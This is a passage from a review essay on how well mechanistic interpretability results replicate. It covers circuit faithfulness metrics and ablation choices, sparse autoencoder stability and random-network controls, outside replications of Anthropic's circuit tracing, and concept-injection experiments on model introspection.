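- If A's output is replaced with zero, the circuit scores 0 and its faithfulness is 0 percent.

The first test measures how the model selects a name once it is going to produce one, while the second also measures how it determines that a name should come next, so neither test is wrong. Miller and colleagues make the same point about the real circuit and conclude that researchers must specify the ablation as well as the prompts to define a task.

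They list six such choices, including whether to replace whole components or only the connections between them, what to replace them with, and whether to do so at every token position. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

For the indirect-object circuit, replacing connections gave much higher scores than replacing whole heads. Replacing activations with those from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and doing so at every token position lowered the scores further. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions but had tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections at those positions, the closest match to the original description, the median score was well over 100 percent. The circuit therefore outperformed the full model, so the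 connections left out of it must have lowered the model's performance.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Both pairs average 3, so averaging first gives a faithfulness of 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 80 and 200, which average 140 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. In this example, that hides that the circuit didn't match the full model on either prompt. It similarly hid how widely the real circuit's scores varied on single prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

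Miller and colleagues also explained why the automated search of Conmy and colleagues had recovered two tiny compiled programs perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but poorly when it replaced them with activations from other prompts. One program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every prompt of the same length, so replacing that signal with the one from another prompt changes nothing, although replacing it with zero breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, so a search that used other prompts scored lower for leaving it out. When Miller and colleagues instead scored the searches against the circuit that is correct for replacement with activations from other prompts, all three search methods they tested recovered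 both programs perfectly.

This is a partial defence of circuit research, because the search had worked but was scored against a reference circuit that was wrong for the test. An outsider could hardly have known this from the score alone. Miller and colleagues had the official code for the automated search, and they still thank Conmy for helping them understand and reproduce it.

### Does the better circuit get the better score?

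A score that depends on the method could still help researchers choose between circuits if they use the same method throughout. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* with pairs of circuits of equal size. They made most of the pairs by swapping some parts of a published circuit for parts outside it. They gave each circuit a faithfulness score based on how closely its probabilities matched the full model's. They then checked on new prompts how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for the greater-than task, a correct one. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit that did worse on this check had the higher faithfulness score.

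These are the percentages of misranked pairs for four tasks in language models:

| Task | Activations from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

For the greater-than task, scores based on replacing activations with zeros ranked circuits less accurately than chance. Misranking was much less common when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and choosing circuits by score then reduced agreement by only 1 to 4 percentage points on average. But the circuits in this table came from controlled edits. Among circuits produced by automated search methods, the misranking rate with activations from other prompts was higher, at 13.2 to 24.4 percent.

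Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the altered signals that reach a circuit when the rest of the network is disabled. A circuit may score well because it performs well on these altered signals, even if it describes the intact network poorly. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, 96 of the rankings reversed.

The comparison has a weakness, however, because Geng and colleagues also measured the circuits' answers with the rest of the network disabled, using activations from other prompts. Their reference score is therefore of the same family as the faithfulness scores in the first column and naturally agrees best with them. Some misranking is also inevitable because one measure compares all the probabilities and the other compares only the final answer. The results are good evidence against using zeros to choose between circuits, but they do not show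 that the higher-ranked circuit in each pair is the true mechanism.

### The same steps, carried out by different heads

These scores were proving fragile, but *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found more stability than one might expect. The team looked for four known circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had saved each model at 154 points during training, so the team could follow the circuits across 300 billion tokens.

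They first worked out by hand how the fully trained 160-million-parameter model identifies indirect objects, following the original analysis of GPT-2. Most of the same kinds of head were there, working in the same three steps. The team then measured how much each step contributed at earlier points in training and in larger models:

share = effect of ablating the named heads / effect of ablating every head that could play that part

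After the circuit formed, these shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the final step. They stayed fairly steady for the rest of training.

The individual heads changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance hardly changed. A replicator who looked for a particular head in a later version of the same model could therefore report a failed replication even though the algorithm was intact.

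The larger models used duplicate-token heads, but the 160-million-parameter model did not. Negative name-mover heads hurt performance in GPT-2, but in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong name.

A share of 50 percent means a second mechanism could also contribute substantially, and the measurements could only track the algorithm the team had already found. Tigges and colleagues also warn that their tasks were simple enough for small models and that all the models came from one family trained on the same data. But they checked what each group of heads does and how it affects the next, rather than relying on a single faithfulness score. This makes the agreement harder to explain as a product of one ablation method.

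They followed only one training run for each model size, so they could not tell which features of a circuit depend on the random seed. Trott's comparison of Pythia seeds partly addresses this, but it covers only previous-token heads. The timing of these heads was much more consistent across seeds than their position. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. The larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether they have the same function in each network.

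He also argues that it would matter whether a circuit generalises even if software could map the circuits of any new model, because researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the maps. The findings of Miller and colleagues suggest a more practical reason, which is that two automated maps may differ because of the ablation method rather than the models.

### Circuits that are not unique

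Circuit researchers usually average their measurements over many prompts and look for one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that this can produce a single circuit even when the prompts call for different mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with an unrelated task, remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit failed on the box task, with a faithfulness of −0.17, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. But a search on the mixed prompts returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, which matched or exceeded the scores of the separate circuits on their own tasks.

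This circuit was mostly two mechanisms combined. Of its connections, 28 percent appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, and 55 percent only in the boxes circuit. A researcher could not have told from the faithfulness score that the supposed single task was really two.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object prompts, and found a circuit for each variant. They made 136 comparisons between variants across three models. In 43, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two did, and in 7, neither did. None of the seven pairs of indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small worked in both directions.

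A one-way failure doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms, because the harder variant may use everything the easier one does plus a few extra parts. Nainani and colleagues found roughly this in 2024 for variations on the original indirect-object prompts. The seven failures in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. These results don't contradict Tigges and colleagues, who used one style of prompt throughout. They showed that a mechanism can persist through training, but not that the model uses it for every sentence of that kind.

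*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) reports a different kind of ambiguity in Mamba-2, a language model that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to all the earlier tokens. Jiang and Zhang used a probe to pick out 254 heads that respond strongly to the start of a text. Disabling these heads did great damage. On a test in which the model had to retrieve a fact from a long passage, its successes fell from 30 out of 30 to none. Disabling a second set of heads, chosen by a different criterion, did at least as much damage to the model's predictions just after the start of a text, and the two sets had only 13 heads in common. The usual inference from such damage, that the disabled heads are the circuit, therefore does not hold here.

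This shows that damage from ablation alone cannot identify a circuit. Removing either set of heads might cause damage because both belong to one larger circuit. The finding may also depend on Mamba-2's design, in which many channels share one gate. Jiang and Zhang found no comparable overlap of several sets in four Pythia transformers, and in the older Mamba-1, where the channels have separate gates, the probe did pick out the units that mattered.

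### How many features survive a new seed?

Researchers can retrain a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from a new seed without changing the language model. If the SAE finds the features that the model uses, the retrained SAE should find mostly the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the starting weights differed. The team then compared them as follows:

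1. Pair each feature in the first SAE with a different feature in the second, so that the encoder directions are as similar as possible overall.
2. Do the same with the decoder directions.
3. Count a feature as shared if it has the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that partner in both.

Only 42 percent of the features were shared. In a larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. When the team trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in each still appeared in none of the others.

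Earlier researchers, who used smaller SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, had reported that more than 90 percent of features recurred in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose mainly used the newer TopK design, and they confirmed that the older design is more stable. They also found that overlap rises with longer training and, in agreement with Robert Huben's 2023 results, falls as the dictionary grows. The studies' results therefore differ mostly because the researchers tested different SAEs.

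Features that don't recur across seeds are often still real. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could recognise the relevant passages fairly reliably. Features that appeared with more seeds were easier to interpret on average, but many that appeared only once were also clear. A dictionary has room for a limited number of features, so it may include different real ones each time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing up a network's activations and should not be treated as a complete list of what the network uses.

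Recurrence does not guarantee that a feature is meaningful either, since Nanda's two SAEs agreed on a direction that turned out to be a by-product of training. SAEs can also agree because they share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned privately from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same one. Other researchers had successfully matched features between neighbouring layers using that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared seed. Publishing the weights had not made users aware of the shared seed, which could affect their conclusions.

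### Interpretable features from random networks

A more drastic control is an untrained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (first released as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*), Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored the features automatically by having a separate language model describe each one and then judge whether the right tokens were marked in other passages.

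Features from trained and random networks often received similar scores, especially in the larger models. As a further control, the team gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated, and scores fell almost to chance. In a random network, every occurrence of a word still enters as the same vector, and the random layers therefore preserve much of a pattern that an SAE can find.

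Anthropic ran a similar control in 2023. The automated scores in the paper's appendix were higher for the transformer with shuffled weights than for the real one, but the shuffled transformer's features were less impressive. Many responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". The rest responded to apparently arbitrary bits of computer code or mathematical typesetting, and Bricken and colleagues could not make sense of them. They concluded that training gives a network much richer structure than the text alone provides. Heap and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for the opposite result, that the scores separated trained from random networks well.

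Single-token features probably explain why uninteresting features could score highly. If a feature is active on every "span" and nowhere else, it is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity perfectly. Heap and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it stayed low. They stress that they do not claim SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, and they cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and others of transformers trained on chess, in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

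Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead. They used a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and fixed either the SAE's encoder or its decoder at random values. In a third version, the decoder directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. These restricted SAEs did almost as well as normal ones:

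| Test | Normal SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction that starts out unrelated to a concept can move until its similarity to the concept is 0.6 and still have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is far above chance. In the other two versions, half of the SAE could still learn freely. But Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, and their results do show this.

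Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They used 32 times as many features as dimensions, a more realistic ratio than the two-to-one in Conjecture's successful 2022 test. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 percent.

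This makes it hard to say which SAE is best. TopK did best on the artificial data but was less stable across seeds than the older ReLU design. BatchTopK, which the SAELens guide recommends instead, did badly here. Newcomers who follow the guide are relying on other people's tests, and different tests would have led to different advice.

### The case for statistical controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis at the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had run many tests without correcting for how many they ran, so some came out positive by chance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 200 tests should produce about ten positive results even when there is no real effect.

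The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, using random weights and 300 film reviews. Many of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A standard correction would remove the weak correlations. The probe's success is a harder problem because the probe does beat guessing, but its success is not evidence of what the network learned in training.

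The paper's proposed remedy is to treat an interpretation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and compare it with the result of the same analysis on a network that lacks the supposed mechanism. When the paper applies this test to probes, some findings disappear and others shrink considerably.

Unlike a dead fish, a random network still processes the text it is given. Favourable and unfavourable reviews contain different words, so a probe can detect a genuine difference between them. The right control therefore depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this and suggests alternatives, such as randomising only some layers or using a partly trained model. Garg's baseline for Othello-GPT, a board on which discs never flip, was a similarly specific control.

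Controls of this kind cannot settle every dispute, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same measurements. This can happen when there are too few measurements or when the network has several mechanisms that would each be enough on their own. More prompts or a stricter significance test will not show which explanation is right. The paper recommends restricting which explanations to consider when there are too few measurements, and designing more specific interventions when there are several mechanisms. Stander and colleagues had already taken the second approach in the dispute over shuffles, where they looked for an intervention that would have different results under the two explanations.

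### DeepMind gives SAEs a lower priority

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Its members had introduced JumpReLU, repaired ghost gradients and released Gemma Scope, so inexperience is a much less likely reason for their poor results with SAEs than it would be for a newcomer's.

The announcement came two months after the papers on seeds and random networks, but the team based it mainly on its own experiment. The team tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds that had not appeared in the training examples. Ordinary linear probes on the model's activations worked very well. Detectors built from SAE features did clearly worse on unfamiliar requests, even though a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. Training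 the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

The team also pointed to known weaknesses of SAEs, such as missing concepts and features with unexplained gaps in their activity. It did not see enough evidence that further work would soon make them better than simpler methods at something useful. SAEs had still helped the team explore data and notice misleading patterns, and it planned to keep using them as one tool among several.

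One task is a narrow basis for judging a technique, and this one favoured probes, which need labelled examples of what they detect. SAEs need no labels, so their main attraction is that they might find something nobody thought to look for. But the team's test was fair in one important respect, because it compared SAEs with the method a sensible engineer would otherwise have used. Much earlier work had compared them only with single neurons or other SAEs.

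DeepMind continued some work on SAEs, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for every size of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. That month, members of the team argued that interpretability researchers should choose problems for their practical value, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks whose results they can check.

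## 2025 to 2026: Repeating results first found inside closed models

Anthropic never released the networks in which its researchers studied induction heads in 2022, so outsiders could look for the heads only in other models. They faced the same obstacle with two results from 2025, both about commercial Claude models with secret weights. In one, researchers traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to reach an answer. In the other, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported that a researcher had altered its activations.

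People outside Anthropic can prompt Claude and read its replies, but they can't read or change its activations. This means they can't directly check the claim that Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, works out "Texas" before it answers "Austin". They can test whether the tracing method gives sensible results on an open model, and whether that model also goes through Texas, but this wouldn't settle whether Haiku does. *Planning or Improvisation?* had the same limit in its study of rhymes, since the original result was about Haiku.

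### Tracing a circuit

The tracing method comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), which Anthropic published with a companion paper on Haiku. The method relies on a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder therefore approximates the layer's computation, while the related sparse autoencoder (SAE) only reconstructs the activation it is given.

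Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a_k = JumpReLU(E_k · x_k)

ŷ_n = D_1→n · a_1 + D_2→n · a_2 + … + D_n→n · a_n

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, a_k contains the activations of that layer's features, ŷ_n is the predicted MLP output at layer n, and E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices. A cross-layer transcoder can represent a feature that matters at ten layers once, while separate transcoders for each layer might learn ten near-copies of it. This makes the circuit much easier to read. Training minimises the squared errors at all layers plus a tanh sparsity penalty like the one in Anthropic's January 2025 recipe for SAEs.

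Substituting these features for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. It is a rough copy. The best one for an 18-layer research model agreed with the original about the likeliest next token on only half of a set of test prompts. For a single prompt, researchers therefore correct it and proceed as follows:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
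2. Build a local replacement model, which reuses these saved values and adds an error term at every layer and position, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there.
3. Draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The weight of an edge is the source's activity times the strength of its connection to the target.
4. Prune the graph. Keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 percent of what remains.
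5. Label the features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change some features in the original model, and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

With attention fixed and the MLP layers replaced, the contributions to a feature simply add up. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives the following (the numbers are invented):

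| Source | Activity × connection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" features | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Say a capital" features | 2 × 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "Dallas" features, directly | 1 × 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error terms | | −0.1 |

The total is 2.4, so the feature is active. Without the "Texas" features it would be 0.9, below the threshold. So according to the graph, suppressing them should switch off "say Austin". The last step tests this on the real model.

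Testing the graphs with interventions is essential, because the local replacement model can match the original's output without working in the same way. Its error terms guarantee exactly the same output on the chosen prompt, even with a very bad transcoder, which would just have larger error terms. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of their interventions generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

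The graphs also leave things out. An error term has no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there. Because attention is fixed, a graph can show what a head moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so a person has to decide how to interpret it.

### Three new implementations

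To help replicators, Ameisen and colleagues published training advice, pseudocode for the pruning and the code for their interactive display. They also estimated the compute needed to train a cross-layer transcoder for two of Google's open models. Training one for Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million features and a billion tokens, would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor. Training one for Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,844 hours. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, that is about $525 and $9,600, far more than a few small SAEs cost.

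Most users no longer have to train their own transcoders. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library for open models that participants in its fellowship programme built with Decode Research (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library computes a graph from ready-made transcoders, displays it, and lets the user set features to chosen values. The website Neuronpedia offers the same graphs without installation.

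Later in 2025, 18 researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind described their combined experience in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). By then, researchers had built three implementations wholly or partly outside Anthropic. The Anthropic fellows' library covered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B, at first with separate transcoders for each layer. EleutherAI had independently released a library called Attribute, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, had written its own code and applied it to GPT-2.

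The Dallas result recurred in Gemma-2-2B. When the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of Dallas's state, features for "Texas" became active before features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also contained shortcuts that led straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model did not depend on the intermediate step alone. The groups reported reproducing many of the original findings, although the mechanisms they found in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku.

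The results on arithmetic were less reassuring. Other researchers had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, much as the Clock networks do. Instead of a helix, the attribution graphs showed features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" the helix, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. If so, many groups could train new transcoders and agree on the lookup table while all missing the helix.

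The joint work also tested Anthropic's advice. Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, as Anthropic had found, though not dramatically. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic had also reported that transcoders became significantly worse without shuffling the training data. The joint report found instead that skipping the shuffle made training less stable but hardly affected the final result, perhaps because large batches make up for it. This correction is valuable to outsiders because a full shuffle requires storing activations from every layer, which takes more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens on the 1-billion-parameter Llama.

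Another correction concerns the pre-act loss, an extra penalty that Anthropic recommended in January 2025 to reduce the number of dead features. Lindsey and colleagues warn that it can keep useless features alive, so a replicator who tracks only the number of dead features may wrongly think a transcoder has improved. They also acknowledge that in many cases the error terms block so many paths that nobody can trace the important circuits.

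### A mechanism that researchers already knew

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire also tried the method on GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Michael Hanna and two colleagues had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons suppress years below the starting year and promote those above it. Conmy and colleagues had used the same circuit to test their automated search.

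Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens, using the simpler ReLU instead of JumpReLU. Its replacement model matched GPT-2's choice of token 59 percent of the time, in line with Anthropic's results. The team followed the published description to write its own code for building and pruning graphs, and used Anthropic's code only to display them. It then selected the features that mattered most on the 1711 prompt and measured which end years each promoted for every possible starting year.

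Many of the features promoted larger numbers, but their effects were less regular than those of the neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" favoured numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

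The reasons offered for this result suggest that the problem lies with the transcoder rather than the 2023 explanation. Goodfire suggests that its own choices may be partly responsible, since it picked features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna's team had combined many, and it used a measurement designed for ordinary neurons. Lindsey and colleagues add that the sparsity penalty probably encourages narrow features. The test is encouraging evidence that the method finds relevant parts without hand-made experiments, but someone with only the graph would probably have described a collection of special cases and missed the simpler rule.

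### How independent was the joint project?

Four of the joint report's 18 authors, including Ameisen and Lindsey, had also written *Circuit Tracing*, and the most widely used library came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The project is therefore best regarded as an extension of the original work by a larger group. The separate software from EleutherAI and Goodfire makes a shared bug unlikely, and the new models rule out the possibility that the results were peculiar to Haiku. But the groups judged their graphs "generally sensible" with the method's inventors on the team, and an outsider might have judged them differently.

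It is also impossible to tell how far the groups would have gotten with Anthropic's paper alone. Goodfire's graph code is the best evidence that the paper was sufficient for implementing the graphs. The joint report added several pages of practical advice on training the transcoders, which suggests that the groups had to learn much more about training than Anthropic had written down.

A later forum post, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, raised a problem with the design itself. Suppose a network computes X from its input at layer 1, then Y from X at layer 2. A cross-layer feature at layer 1 can write to the output of both layers, so it can produce both X and Y. The transcoder then needs one active feature instead of two, which reduces its penalty, but the graph shows one step where the network takes two. The post demonstrates this in a toy network with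 known workings and reports preliminary signs of it in real language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes gave very different explanations of the same behaviour.

On the Dallas prompt, this flaw would hide the step through Texas and exaggerate the shortcut to Austin. It therefore can't explain why researchers found the Texas step, but it is a reason to distrust a cross-layer graph that shows only a shortcut.

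### The same circuit in ordinary neurons

The best outside evidence for the Texas step comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper repeated the case study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoders. None of its authors had worked on the original study. Their method needs no training and produces no error terms, because neurons are part of the network rather than an approximation of it.

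Researchers had largely given up on neurons as units for circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons did not test neurons fairly, because they used the output of the MLP layer, after the network has mixed its neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons accounted almost entirely for how the model matches verbs to singular or plural subjects, a circuit as compact as one made of SAE features. Ameisen and colleagues had themselves expected graphs of raw neurons to yield many insights.

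For the question about Dallas, the method picked out 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues read automatically generated descriptions of them, selected 23, and sorted these into the original study's six categories: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. Suppressing any group except "state" changed the top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. In a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

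The team knew the six categories in advance and hand-picked fewer than a tenth of the neurons, so the resemblance between the two diagrams is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the labels also fit poorly. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un". The interventions are more convincing, although the team could pick a different factor for each group. Together they make it unlikely that the Texas step was an artifact of the transcoder.

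Arora and colleagues also repeated part of the work on addition. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose influence depended on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one good match for each of the ten digits, similar to the features Anthropic had found for particular last digits. The search succeeded because the team knew what to look for. The neurons' automatic descriptions referred to things like numbers and dates but not to this role, so a replicator who relied on them would have missed it.

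### Asking a model whether something has changed inside it

Anthropic's other 2025 result was far cheaper to repeat, because it needed no transcoder. Jack Lindsey, who describes it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), wanted to know whether a model's statements about its internal state depend on that state. He obtained a vector for a word such as "dust" by recording the model's activations on "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to the residual stream while it read the question and answered:

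h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the residual stream at one layer, v is the word's vector, and α is the strength of the injection.

Such an injection makes a model more likely to say "dust" anyway, so naming the word proves little. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the thought correctly. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 percent. As a control, Lindsey made the same injections while asking unrelated questions to which the answer is no, and the model did not say yes more often.

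Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that they could not replicate Lindsey's paper directly because the model is not accessible outside Anthropic. Outside researchers instead reused Lindsey's prompt and his list of 50 words on other models, and only had to search for a suitable layer and strength in each. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Vogel had already reproduced the detection result in 2025 in an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

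The largest repetition is by Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They built on the code of another replicator, Parikh, and added 771 words to Lindsey's list. Their results varied greatly with the layer they injected:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
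| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These are percentages of coherent answers only, so they are not directly comparable with the figure for Opus 4.1, but they show that the basic pattern is not unique to Claude.

When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 percent of the time. If it had partly recognised the injected concept, its wrong answers should have resembled that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual without knowing what, and that they name the right concept mainly because the injection pushes them to talk about it. Correct naming dropped sharply when the injection stopped before the model began its answer, which supports this conclusion.

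### A bias towards yes

An injection might also make a model say yes to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Injections into the model's first layer seemed to give up to 97 percent detection accuracy, after the researchers corrected for its usual preference for no. They then asked control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the highest strength, the injection moved the score for yes, relative to no, by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on the control questions. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across all 40 combinations of layer and strength.

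*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation for the same model but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that there was no bias because the average signal on the control question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" was close to zero. The correlation can't show which conclusion is right because it doesn't measure the size of the shifts. A tiny change in one answer can correlate perfectly with a large change in another. Hahami and colleagues compared the sizes and found them almost equal, so their conclusion has better support.

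They still found that the model had some ability to detect injections. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model answered correctly up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83 percent accuracy. A general tendency to say yes cannot explain either result. The model could do both tasks only when the injections were in early layers.

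Lederman and Mahowald found little bias on plain factual questions in their large models, but they also tried controls closer to the original prompt. They asked Qwen whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often as when asked about itself, so they set those layers aside. Even at a layer that passed this test, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 percent of coherent answers. It answered yes to the original question more often than that, so some of the effect remained. They had interpreted the control about another model differently in an earlier version of the paper, and they explain the change in an appendix.

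The prompt's wording can reverse a result. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about how introspection might work made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model better at detecting injections but reduced the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75 to 38 percent. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), researchers tested injections in models that process images as well as text, and added a second direction that makes the model readier to report an injection. With one prompt, the model named the right concept in 39 percent of trials. With another, false alarms rose to 83 percent, and "apple" was again among the answers. With a version of Lindsey's introduction, the model said yes in 39 percent of trials but correctly reported the injected concept as a thought in under 3 percent.

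A negative result under one prompt is therefore hard to interpret, since a different prompt might have worked. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) partly addresses this by including a model trained to detect injections. The paper's measurements detected that model's ability very clearly, so a negative result in an ordinary model is less likely to be caused by a flaw in the test.

### Noticing an injection or noticing anything odd

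Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel raised an objection that no control for yes-bias can address. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual in every injection trial, so a model that only notices something odd would score the same as one that specifically detects injections. They added a condition in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with some concept.

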